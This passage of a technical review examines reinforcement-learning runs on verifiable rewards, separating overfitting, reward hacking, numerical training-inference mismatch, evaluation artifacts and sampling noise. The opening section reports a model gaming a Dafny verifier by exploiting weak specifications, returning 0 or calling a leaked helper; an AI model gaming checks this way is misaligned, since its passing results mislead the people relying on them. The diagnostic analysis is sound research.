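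### A run with mixed causes

Max Tan's 2026 MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a run that had both a flawed reward and signs of overfitting. The model had to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. The specification includes postconditions, which are formal statements of what must be true of the program's output. If the postconditions are too weak, a useless program can pass verification.

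Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 tasks and used another 265 for validation. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. The reward function also gave 0 to programs that changed the specification or turned off verification. Each training step used 16 tasks with eight rollouts each, so one pass through the training set took about 38 steps.

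| Checkpoint | Passes | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | not reported | 0.022 |
| Best validation score (step 430) | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Last evaluation (step 500) | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Tan interprets the last two rows as a sign of overfitting. He also examined the programs the model had written for five validation tasks and found that some of the reward came from weak specifications. In one task, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. In another, the specification included a helper function that computed the required area of farmland, and the model's program called it. Over the run, the model's programs for these tasks became shorter and settled into repeated templates.

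Under a stricter check with hidden tests, the program that returns 0 would almost always fail, but the one that calls the helper would pass because the helper gives the right area every time. It would pass even though the model never worked out the calculation. Calling the helper is a hack only if the task was to write the algorithm without help.

The run provides two of the four scores in the diagnostic table, both from the training verifier. The only evidence for the stricter check comes from the five inspected tasks, all from the validation set. This is too little evidence to measure how much of the reward came from exploiting weak specifications, but it suggests which part of the curves reward hacking can explain.

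The training and validation tasks came from the same collection. Tricks such as returning a constant or calling a helper also work on new tasks with the same weakness, so they raise both reward curves. They probably account for some of the rise in validation reward from 0.022 to 0.581, but they don't readily explain why the two curves later separated.

Weak specifications may have been common. Tan later had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the same original source passed his filter, which required a faithful specification, little leakage of the solution and some difficulty. The filter also removed tasks that were merely easy, so the other 481 were not necessarily exploitable.

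The later separation could have come from overfitting, from exploits tied to particular training tasks (such as learning which helper to call in each one), or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility here. The drop from 0.581 to 0.539 is about 11 tasks out of 265, and with one sampled program per task, each validation score has a standard error of about 0.03. The peak was also the highest of about 100 noisy validation scores, so it was probably partly luck, and later scores would tend to be lower even if the model had stopped changing.

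The training figures may be even noisier, because each step used only 16 tasks. If 0.595 and 0.752 are averages for single steps, the standard error of each could be around 0.1. Because programs earn partial credit for compiling, a validation reward of 0.539 means that Dafny verified between 48.8 and 53.9 percent of them, depending on how many of the rest compiled. The range for a reward of 0.581 is 53.4 to 58.1 percent. The two ranges overlap slightly, so the rewards alone don't establish that fewer programs passed verification at the end.

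Tan's rerun on filtered tasks can't isolate the effect of removing weak specifications, because it also used different tasks and a different output format from the first run. He used 919 training and 230 test tasks from the larger benchmark. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward fell over the same 30 steps, from 0.197 to 0.090. Because both fell together, overfitting is an unlikely cause, and some instability in the optimization is more plausible.

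The first run therefore contains clear examples of hacking and a possible case of overfitting. To separate them, someone would need to sample several programs for every training and validation task from the checkpoints at steps 430 and 500, then measure the gap between training and validation separately for tasks with sound specifications and tasks with weak ones. If the gap widened on the soundly specified tasks too, overfitting would be the better explanation.

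### When the optimization breaks down

Numerical collapse can happen even with a perfect verifier. In an early version of their experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues trained with the exact reward, and one run still fell to a true reward of 0.401 on a test of only eight requests. That version didn't limit the size of the gradient. It also used twice the learning rate of the later version and half as many rollouts per group, so the missing limit may not have been the only cause.

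Collapse can also come from the way most RLVR systems run the model. An inference engine generates the rollouts quickly, and a separate training engine computes the gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two engines can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because they differ in numerical precision and in the order of their calculations. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

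The mismatch for a token $a_t$, given the text $s_t$ before it, is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{rollout}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the probability from the training engine and $\pi_{\text{rollout}}$ is the probability from the inference engine. If the engines agreed exactly, $\delta_t$ would always be 0. In practice its average size is small, but for some tokens it comes close to 1, so the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7. Training then updates the model on rollouts that, in effect, came from a slightly different model.

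*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch. The researchers built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match those of the training engine bit for bit. They then trained the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two separate runs, one with VeXact and one with vLLM, a widely used inference engine. Both runs used the same math problems and verifier.

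The vLLM run improved at first, then deteriorated after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067, or from about nine of the 30 problems to two. Its gradient norms also became unstable. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME accuracy of 0.534, or about 16 problems. The fall in the vLLM run's training reward rules out overfitting, which its AIME curve alone could have suggested, and the VeXact run shows that the model could learn much more from the same training problems.

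A smaller test suggests how the damage begins. The researchers checked whether each update moved token probabilities in the direction indicated by their advantages. During the first ten steps of training on grade-school math problems, 17.3 percent of tokens moved the wrong way with the ordinary engine, compared with none with VeXact.

The usual warning signs don't always appear in time. The same researchers trained a smaller Qwen3 model with GRPO. In one run, the training engine recalculated each token's earlier probability for GRPO's ratio. Training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 during the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and ended near zero after step 1,665. The usual estimates of KL divergence stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, and gradient norms spiked only later. In another run, the earlier probability came directly from the inference engine, and reward fell to about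 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss. With VeXact, reward stayed around 0.93, and repeats with other random seeds also favored VeXact.

A few tokens with large mismatches can matter more than the average mismatch. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traced many collapses to a few tokens in a rollout, sometimes only one. The inference engine might give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the training engine gave it about 0.01. For the other tokens in the same rollout, the average difference was around 0.001. A batch average could easily hide the problem, so it's better to log the largest differences too.

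The LongCat-Next developers also found that entropy, gradient norms and the mismatch rose together. The direction of the entropy change is a useful clue, because entropy falls when a model concentrates on a few solutions but rose sharply in these collapses.

Researchers disagree about how far rounding alone explains the growth of the mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the mismatch into a numerical part, which stays roughly constant during training, and a part that changes as the model does. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as a failure of optimization, tied to noisy gradients and to how the model changes over the run. The paper's method lowers the learning rate when the average response length surges, which the paper identifies as an early warning. The two accounts are compatible if small rounding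 differences start the mismatch and unstable updates make it worse. The VeXact comparison shows that removing the mismatch can prevent a collapse, but not that every collapse starts with a mismatch.

Tests of general knowledge offer another check. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that scores on tests such as MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, normally change little in this stage of training but can fall by 10 to 20 points when something in the setup is badly broken. It would be surprising if overfitting to a few thousand math problems caused such a large drop, so the software is a good place to look first.

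### False reversals

Measured held-out accuracy can fall even when the model hasn't got worse, because the scoring script may extract the wrong part of the model's text as the final answer. For example, if a solution ends with "the tank is full after 45 minutes, 15 minutes ahead of schedule", a script that takes the last number will extract 15 instead of 45.

A mismatch between the training verifier and the evaluation script can look like overfitting. For example, the verifier might read the answer from a marked box, while the evaluation script takes the last number in the text. If the model starts adding a remark that contains a number after the box, the training reward keeps rising because the verifier ignores the remark, but the evaluation script starts marking correct solutions as wrong. According to Lambert, formatting alone can take a model's score from 60 percent to near zero.

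Grading the saved answers again with a second extraction method reveals this kind of error without any new sampling. Running the evaluation script on the training problems also helps. If accuracy appears to fall there too while the training verifier's score rises, the two programs are grading the same kind of answer differently. In the diagnostic table this looks like reward hacking, because the faulty script can be mistaken for a stricter check. Someone then has to read a sample of the answers they grade differently to find out which program is wrong.

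Length limits cause similar errors. If solutions get longer during training and the evaluation allows fewer tokens than training did, the script cuts off some solutions before they reach an answer and counts them as failures. Logging the share of answers that are cut off or unreadable makes these errors easy to spot.

Different decoding settings can make training reward and held-out accuracy diverge even when every answer is read correctly. Suppose a model's most likely answer is correct on 70 percent of problems, both in the training set and outside it, and the model never solves the rest. If it gives that correct answer 60 percent of the time at the training temperature, its sampled accuracy is 42 percent. At temperature 0 it always gives its most likely answer, so its accuracy is 70 percent. If training makes it give the correct answer 95 percent of the time on the problems it can solve,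 sampled accuracy rises to 66.5 percent, while accuracy at temperature 0 stays at 70. A plot of sampled training reward and held-out accuracy at temperature 0 will show the first rising and the second staying flat, although the model improved equally on both sets of problems.

Sampled accuracy and accuracy at temperature 0 can even move in opposite directions on the same problem. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and its most common wrong answer 35 percent, and after training the figures are 45 and 46 percent. Sampled accuracy has risen five points, but the model's answer at temperature 0 has changed from right to wrong. Comparing training and held-out problems at the same temperature, with the same extraction script and length limit, removes these artifacts.

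Some variation remains even when all the settings match. Lambert reports that during the development of Olmo 3, an open language model, the developers ran the same evaluations three times on each of 14 models. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.25 points on MATH. On AIME 2024 it was 0.54 points even after averaging 32 answers per problem. Batch size and the way the inference software divides its work across processors also changed the scores. A one-point fall on GPQA between two checkpoints could therefore disappear on a rerun.

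## What the logs of long training runs show

In the run by Chen and colleagues, held-out accuracy stopped rising but did not clearly fall. Between pass 5 and pass 20, the model's success rate on its 7,500 training problems rose from 68.69 to 77.06 percent, while its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed near 72 percent. At pass 5 the model did worse on the training problems than on MATH-500, so the point where the training and test curves cross has no special meaning.

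Chen and colleagues also tested the model on two harder benchmarks: OlympiadBench, with 675 competition problems, and MinervaMath, with 272 undergraduate problems in mathematics and science. The average scores on the two were:

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| Pass 5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| Pass 20 | 37.7 | 70.6 |

Nearly all of the gain in Pass@1 came in the first five passes. Pass@256 fell by about 4.5 points in those five passes and by about as much again in the next fifteen, as the model lost problems that it could once have solved in 256 attempts.

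The final Pass@256 matches the scores that Chen and colleagues list for plain REINFORCE, which keeps reinforcing correct rollouts on problems the model already solves. They also trained a model with a variant called W-RF, which gives correct rollouts less weight than wrong ones. Its accuracy kept creeping up:

| W-RF run | Pass 5 | Pass 10 | Pass 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Pass@1 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 76.5 |
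| OlympiadBench, Pass@1 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 38.5 |
| MinervaMath, Pass@1 | 36.0 | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| MATH-500, Pass@256 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| OlympiadBench, Pass@256 | 77.4 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| MinervaMath, Pass@256 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 77.9 |

Both runs made the same number of passes over the same problems, so that much repetition doesn't always cause a plateau after pass 5. But W-RF gained only two to three points over fifteen passes. Chen and colleagues also report its final Pass@1 on MATH-500 as 76.5 in one table and 75.5 in another. With 256 answers per problem, sampling noise should be around a tenth of a point, so the one-point difference has some other cause, perhaps a difference in scoring or a second training run.

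### A decline on AIME

*RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which test accuracy did fall. Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the algorithm and 17,000 mathematics problems from *DAPO* (2025), an open-source reinforcement learning system. Training reward rose for more than 700 steps. In one place, they write that accuracy on AIME 2024 stalled or declined from about step 140, and in another that it peaked around step 300 and then declined steadily. Pass@32 on the same test also stalled or fell.

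Whether repetition could be responsible depends on how many passes the model had made by then. Zeng and colleagues equate 750 steps with about 45 passes, which implies a batch of

$$\frac{17{,}000 \times 45}{750} \approx 1{,}020 \text{ problems per step}$$

At that rate, the model had made about 8 passes by step 140 and 18 by step 300. Repetition therefore remains a serious explanation for the stall in accuracy, though it would have been a weak one if accuracy had stalled during the first pass or two.

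The decline may also reflect a mismatch between the training problems and the test. Zeng and colleagues did not hold out any of the 17,000 problems for the curve, so AIME had to stand in for new problems of the same kind. They describe AIME as outside the training distribution when they introduce the decline, but later suggest that it resembles the training set more closely than their other benchmarks do. The model may have kept improving on new problems like those in the training set while its accuracy on AIME fell.

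The optimization was also becoming unstable. The gradient norm stayed manageable for about 600 steps, then jumped above 50, and training collapsed near step 750. The curve after step 600 is therefore poor evidence of overfitting. Steps 300 to 600 are better evidence because training reward was rising and the gradients had not yet exploded, although smaller instabilities could already have been harming training.

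Entropy generally increased over the run. Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline partly to overspecialization, which should usually lower entropy. The rise fits better with the numerical problems that the LongCat-Next developers reported.

To compare models, Zeng and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best AIME 2024 score from the first 600 steps. Its results on four benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy, before → after | Pass@32, before → after |
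|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.0 → 31.0 | 46.7 → 63.3 |
| MinervaMath | 8.5 → 18.4 | 31.6 → 29.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 8.0 → 19.8 | 36.2 → 30.0 |
| MATH-500 | 24.7 → 56.8 | 76.0 → 70.2 |

Accuracy at least doubled on all four benchmarks, but Pass@32 fell on every one except AIME. Zeng and colleagues attribute the exception to AIME's similarity to the training problems. However, they chose the checkpoint because it did well on AIME, and this simpler explanation may be enough.

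The starting score on MATH-500 also depends on the evaluation setup. Zeng and colleagues report 24.7 percent for the base model, and Chen and colleagues report 64.5 percent for the same model. The weights are identical, so the 40-point gap must come from the prompt, the length limit, the sampling or the scoring. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the reference answer, and they found that this raised the base model's scores. They interpret the gains from short RLVR runs partly as the model learning to present its answers as instructed. Much of a steep early rise in held-out accuracy can therefore come from better formatting, which can make the later plateau look like a sharper slowdown in mathematical ability than it was.

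### Problems learned and problems forgotten

A flat accuracy curve can hide a lot of turnover. Zeng and colleagues measured it by sampling 32 solutions to each validation problem at many checkpoints and comparing every pair of checkpoints. For an earlier step *i* and a later step *j*, the learning matrix records the share of validation problems that the model could solve at *j* but not at *i*. The forgetting matrix records the share that it could solve at *i* but not at *j*. The two are linked by

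$$\text{solvable at } j - \text{solvable at } i = \text{learned} - \text{forgotten}$$

so equal amounts of learning and forgetting leave the total unchanged.

The model learned to solve new problems throughout the run, but forgetting often exceeded 10 percent and reached 35 percent, mostly between checkpoints that were far apart. Early in training, the model learned more than it forgot. Later, it forgot about as much as it learned, and sometimes more. Zeng and colleagues attribute the stalled curve to this change.

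Some of this turnover must be chance. Suppose an unchanging model solves a problem 2 percent of the time. It has about a 48 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 tries, so between two checkpoints the problem will count as "forgotten" about 25 percent of the time (0.48 × 0.52) and as "learned" equally often. If a third of the validation problems were like this, the matrices would show about 8 percent forgetting and 8 percent learning with no real change. A forgetting rate of 10 percent is therefore close to what chance could produce.

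The 35 percent figure is harder to attribute to chance. Sampling noise alone would produce an average forgetting rate of at most 25 percent, and only if the model had a 50 percent chance of solving every problem. But 35 percent is the largest value in a big matrix, so luck probably inflated it, and it amounts to only ten or eleven of 30 problems. The stronger evidence of real forgetting is that it grew with the distance between checkpoints, since sampling noise would affect neighboring checkpoints as much as distant ones.

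Zeng and colleagues also measured how many pairs of adjacent words the solutions shared. Solutions from the same checkpoint typically scored above 0.26, and solutions from different checkpoints below 0.2, with less overlap the further apart the checkpoints were. The model was still changing its wording late in the run, which is consistent with real forgetting, though a model can change its wording without losing any ability.

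### A fall on problems of the same kind

The Countdown experiments in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* avoid one weakness of the AIME evidence, because the test puzzles are the same kind as the training puzzles, though none appeared in training. One run was tested on 150 held-out puzzles. For the other, whose checkpoints were already public, the researchers removed every test puzzle that matched one of 50,000 possible training examples, which left 135.

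The first run trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. The second used GRPO. Because a program can list every valid solution to a Countdown puzzle, the researchers could also measure solution coverage, the share of valid solutions that appeared at least once in 320 samples.

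| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 75 | 12.9 | 54.3 | 28.3 |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

In the GRPO run, held-out Pass@1 more than tripled while Pass@256 and coverage fell. In the PPO run, Pass@1 rose until at least step 150 and then fell by 3.8 points, so by the end the model was worse on every measure than at step 150.

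The drop in Pass@256 is too consistent to be noise. With 320 tries per puzzle, the PPO model could solve 91 of the 150 puzzles at step 50. By step 275 it could no longer solve 33 of those and had gained no new ones. If the model had not changed, gains and losses would be about equally likely, and 33 losses with no gains would be like a coin landing heads 33 times in a row. The model still could not solve those 33 puzzles with 2,048 tries each.

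The fall in Pass@1 is less certain. At step 275, the evaluation program could parse an answer in only 29.0 percent of the outputs, and 28.5 percent of the outputs were correct, so nearly every failure was an output the program could not parse. The PPO evaluation allowed 256 tokens, whereas training had allowed 1,024, so the limit may have cut off some solutions. The researchers report that the trade-off between accuracy and breadth persists with other token limits, so truncation is unlikely to explain the lost coverage, but the 3.8-point drop in Pass@1 needs a separate check. Calling that drop overfitting would also require evidence that training reward rose over the same steps, and the checkpoint table contains only held-out scores.

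Some models gain accuracy without this loss of breadth. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* compares the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 before and after its RLVR stage. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Pass@1 rose from 50.8 to 61.3 percent and Pass@64 from 78.4 to 82.8 percent. For a Qwen model of the same size that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, Pass@1 rose from 37.9 to 51.0 percent, while Pass@64 barely changed, from 75.4 to 76.0 percent. These comparisons use only the start and end of training, so they can't show whether either model peaked earlier.

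### Which declines are larger than the noise

For a test with *n* problems and accuracy *a*, the standard error of one score is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

It reaches this value when the model gives one answer per problem, and it is smaller when the score averages many answers. For the tests in these runs, it gives:

| Test | Problems | Accuracy | Standard error of one score | Difference needed between two unrelated scores |
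|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 72% | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Countdown, PPO run | 150 | 30% | 3.7 points | 10.4 points |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 31% | 8.4 points | 23 points |

The last column is the smallest difference that would be significant at the 95 percent level if each score came from its own set of problems.

By this standard, a 500-problem test like MATH-500 would have detected a rise in accuracy as large as the 8.4-point rise in training success. It could easily miss a gain or loss of two or three points, so describing the flat curve as "stopped rising" means only that any change was too small to detect.

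AIME is much noisier. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) scored nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in Pass@1, with the largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. The top of that range is probably the spread between the best and worst runs, because independent sampling on 30 right-or-wrong problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The noise is still large, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Running one small model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by as much as 8 points.

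Averaging several answers per problem reduces noise more for some measures than for others. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for one unchanged Qwen3 model tested with three different seeds. With eight answers per problem, its average accuracy on AIME 2024 was 43.8, 47.5 and 42.9 percent. Its Pass@8 on AIME 2026 ranged from 53.3 to 66.7 percent, a difference of four problems. Averaged over four tests of this size, accuracy varied only from 34.0 to 35.3 percent, so combining several small tests removes much of the noise.

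Zeng and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem, which limits the sampling noise in their AIME accuracy to at most 1.5 points. That noise is unlikely to explain a steady decline over hundreds of steps. But every point on the curve uses the same 30 problems, so a smooth decline is not evidence that accuracy would fall on other problems.

Repeatedly using one small test can also make progress look better than it is. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning did markedly worse on the newer AIME 2025. They compare this to developers tuning their methods to a familiar test. Developers' choices can overfit to the test in this way even if the model has not overfitted to its training problems.

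### Comparing checkpoints problem by problem

Using the same problems for every checkpoint has a big advantage, though. Much of the standard error of a single score comes from the luck of drawing an easy or hard set of problems. An easy set raises the scores of both checkpoints, so most of that luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Only the problems on which the checkpoints differ add to the error. If the later checkpoint loses *b* problems and gains *c*, the change in accuracy and its standard error are

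$$\frac{c-b}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose accuracy on MATH-500 falls from 72 to 69 percent because the model loses 27 problems and gains 12. If the two scores are treated as independent, the three-point fall has a standard error of 2.9 points and is weak evidence of a real decline. Comparing the results problem by problem reduces the standard error to 1.2 points, so the fall is about 2.4 standard errors and probably real. This comparison requires the result for each problem, which researchers have to publish or at least keep.

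The paired comparison helps more when the two models are more similar. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* changed the final PPO checkpoint, or how it was sampled, in several ways and compared each result with the unmodified checkpoint on the same 100 puzzles. For a change that affected only the final answer, the 95 percent interval was less than one point either way. For forcing the model to begin with a different operation, it was nearly seven points, because the effect varied so much from puzzle to puzzle. For mixing some of the checkpoint's layers with those of an earlier one, it was about 3.7 points. With 150 puzzles, the 3.7-point margin would shrink to about 3 points, so a comparison of similar precision would only just separate the 3.8-point fall in Pass@1 from zero.

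Chen and colleagues used the same principle to check their Pass@256 results. They sampled 256 answers per problem from the base model and from later checkpoints, and counted a problem as solvable if at least one answer was correct. A problem with no successes before training and one success afterward proves very little, since a lone success is equally likely to land in either batch. If there are *c* successes in total and the model has not changed, the probability that all of them fall in the later batch is

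$$\binom{256}{c} \bigg/ \binom{512}{c}$$

This is 50 percent for one success, 3.1 percent for five and 0.7 percent for seven.

Across AIME 2025, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, the base model failed to solve 265 problems in 256 tries each. After two passes of training, 70 of these had become solvable, but many of the gains were weak, since only 27 of the 70 had two or more correct answers and only 3 had five or more. By the end of training, at pass 20, the number of solvable problems had dropped to 38.

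Of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, the model at pass 20 failed on 152, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times. It solved only 38 that the base model could not. If training had changed nothing, these 190 problems would have split about evenly, with 95 losses and a standard deviation of about 7, so the actual losses are about eight standard deviations above the expected number. This makes the decline in Pass@256 from the base model to pass 20 the best-established fall in any of these logs, although Pass@1 on the harder benchmarks ended higher than it started.

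That calculation covers only randomness in testing. Chen and colleagues trained one model per method, and a second run with different random choices might have reached its plateau earlier, later or at another level. Adding test problems or sampling more answers can't measure that variation.

### What the curves leave open

By pass 20, Chen and colleagues' model had seen each problem twenty times and gone through over a thousand weight updates. Its learning rate had been falling along a cosine curve, so late updates were smaller than early ones. These factors all change together within a single run, and any of them could affect when held-out accuracy levels off. The model may also have learned all it could from problems of this type, in which case new problems from the same source would have helped no more than the old ones.

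Comparing runs doesn't reveal a common threshold either:

| Turning point | Passes | Steps | Rollouts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, start of plateau | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Zeng and colleagues, earlier estimate | 8 | 140 | 134 |
| Zeng and colleagues, later estimate | 18 | 300 | 288 |

The turning points are closer together in passes than in steps, but this is weak evidence that repetition is the cause. The two runs also used different problems, algorithms and tests, and the other run by Chen and colleagues, with W-RF, was still improving slowly at pass 20.

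Even when researchers sample and score the training and held-out problems in the same way, they can't tell from the curves whether the model recalls some answers or has learned methods that work only on the training problems.

A log also cannot show what would have happened with fresh problems. Finding that out requires a second run of the same length on a larger problem set.

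## Controlled experiments on repetition and training-set size

Tan and colleagues varied how often each problem was reused while holding the total number of problem visits fixed. They found no significant loss of accuracy on held-out problems from the same collection up to a reuse factor of 25, but clear signs of overfitting at 100. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, used Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. A later revision extended the study to 72 billion and kept the reuse result.

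### Fewer problems, the same number of visits

Tan and colleagues drew a separate random subset of problems for each run. If they had taken the smaller subsets from the larger ones, one unrepresentative subset could have distorted several runs. They kept the mix of difficulty the same in every subset and sorted the problems from easy to hard by how often a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved them. Every pass went through the problems in that order. They ran each configuration three times.

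This design still confounds repetition with the order of the problems. If the budget was one pass over the full collection of roughly 50,000 problems, a run with 512 problems per step lasts about 98 steps. At a reuse factor of 1, the model goes from the easiest problem to the hardest once. At 25, it has 2,000 problems and goes from easiest to hardest about every four steps. At 100, all 500 problems fit into a single batch, so no order is left. If the gradual rise in difficulty helps the model learn, losing it would lower accuracy at high reuse factors even if repetition did no harm.

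The point where repetition starts to hurt is unknown because the two reported results are at 25 and 100 passes, and the harm could build up gradually. The effects of repetition and training-set size also can't be separated, because the run with four times as many passes had a quarter as many problems. The model may have overfitted because it saw each problem 100 times or because the subset was too small to represent the whole collection. Under the same assumption about the budget, two more runs would help separate these explanations, one with 2,000 problems for 100 passes and one with 500 problems for 25. Each would need a comparison run of the same length on fresh problems.

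The result weakens the case that repetition caused the plateau Chen and colleagues saw after five passes. If 25 passes over a small set work about as well as fresh problems, five passes over 7,500 problems should do little harm, and fresh problems might have led to the same plateau. But five passes come to 37,500 visits, and their run continued to 150,000, so a budget of 50,000 visits would cover only the start of the plateau.

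Tan and colleagues measured test loss (one minus accuracy), so their result on data reuse doesn't rule out a fall in Pass@256 before 25 passes, like the one in Chen and colleagues' run.

### What a repeated pass is worth

Developers of language models faced the same question earlier, when they began to run short of text for pretraining. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four passes over the same text gave nearly the same loss as training on fresh text. Later passes helped less and less.

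Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, express this as an effective reuse rate, $E(K, N)$. If a model makes $K$ passes over $N$ examples, $E$ is how many times larger the dataset would have to be for a single pass to do equally well. A value of $E = K$ means that repeated examples are as good as new ones. In this notation, the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to their pretraining runs is

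$$E(K) = 1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/R}\right), \qquad R \approx 15.4$$

Four passes over a dataset are then equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh data. The multiple is about 13 for 25 passes and about 16 for 100, and it never exceeds 16.4.

Yan and colleagues object that this formula ignores the size of the dataset. They analyze linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and prove that

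$$E(K, N) \approx \begin{cases} K & \text{if } K \text{ is much smaller than } \log N \\ c \log N & \text{if } K \text{ is much larger than } \log N \end{cases}$$

where $c$ depends on the data. This holds when every direction in the input data varies enough for the model to learn its weight, and when the learning rate is constant and well chosen. With many passes, the expected error above the unavoidable minimum settles at

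$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{2N}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the training labels and $d$ is the number of inputs. The number of passes no longer appears, because more passes can't average out noise that is the same every time. In a second version of the problem, where some features are common and others very rare, the cap on $E$ grows as a power of $N$ instead of its logarithm.

They also pretrained a model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. $E$ had dropped to 75 percent of $K$ after about $0.80 \log N + 5.21$ passes, where $N$ is the dataset size in billions of tokens. If the logarithm is natural, that is about four passes for the smallest dataset and six for the largest, so ten times as much text allowed about two more passes before $E$ dropped to that level.

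RLVR may tolerate repetition better than this because the model generates new rollouts on every pass, whereas regression reuses the same labels with the same noise. The theory also predicts only that extra passes stop helping, so a fall in held-out accuracy needs another explanation.

At first sight, the reuse experiment shows that RLVR does tolerate repetition much better, since 25 passes did about as well as fresh problems. But accuracy in these runs depends only weakly on the amount of data, so the experiment can't measure $E$ precisely. Tan and colleagues fit test loss $L$ as a power of the number of training examples $D$:

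$$L \propto D^{-k}$$

For their seven-billion-parameter base model, $k$ is about 0.05. If 25 passes over the same data helped only as much as 13 passes' worth of fresh data, as in pretraining, the effective amount of data would be smaller by a factor of 1.9, and the loss would be higher by a factor of $1.9^{0.05}$, or about 1.03. That model reached 34 percent accuracy in the first version of the paper, and at that level the higher loss would lower accuracy by about two percentage points.

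A difference of two points would be hard to detect. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the held-out score ranged from 1.4 to 4.2 points. It was 2.6 points for the eight-billion-parameter model, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the difference between two averages of three runs. A result of "no significant degradation" is therefore consistent both with repeated examples being as useful as new ones and with the diminishing returns from repetition known from pretraining.

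By the same calculation, the final score after 100 passes would be about six points lower than with fresh problems. A gap of that size would stand out in a plot of final scores, but it could appear whether the model got worse during training or only stopped improving earlier. A held-out curve over the whole run can show which happened.

### From 2,048 problems down to eight

Baroian and Berger expected that repeating a problem every second step would cause overfitting, but it didn't. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 32 problems at every step and compared it with a run on 13,000 problems. After 100 steps, the first model had made 100 passes through its data and the second a quarter of one. To explain the outcome, they point to earlier work on spurious rewards, which found that some models, including Qwen, improve even when the rewards are random or wrong. If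 this is the reason, good benchmark scores after training on 32 problems don't show that the model learned anything from those particular problems.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested a wider range of training-set sizes, from 8 to 2,048 problems, and more than one model family. They trained Qwen and Llama (Meta's open family) models on mathematics, science questions and two kinds of generated graph puzzle. Before training each model, they sampled 16 of its answers to each problem and kept only problems with at least one right and one wrong answer.

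Every run lasted 496 steps, with 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and one gradient update. For training sets with fewer than 64 problems, they filled the batch with copies. All the runs therefore made 31,744 problem visits, which makes this a reuse experiment too, with far more extreme values:

| Problems in the set | Passes | Rollouts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,968 | 31,744 |
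| 32 | 992 | 7,936 |
| 64 | 496 | 3,968 |
| 512 | 62 | 496 |
| 2,048 | 15.5 | 124 |

Training made more than fifteen passes over even the largest problem set, so the study compares heavy repetition with extreme repetition and includes no run that used fresh problems throughout.

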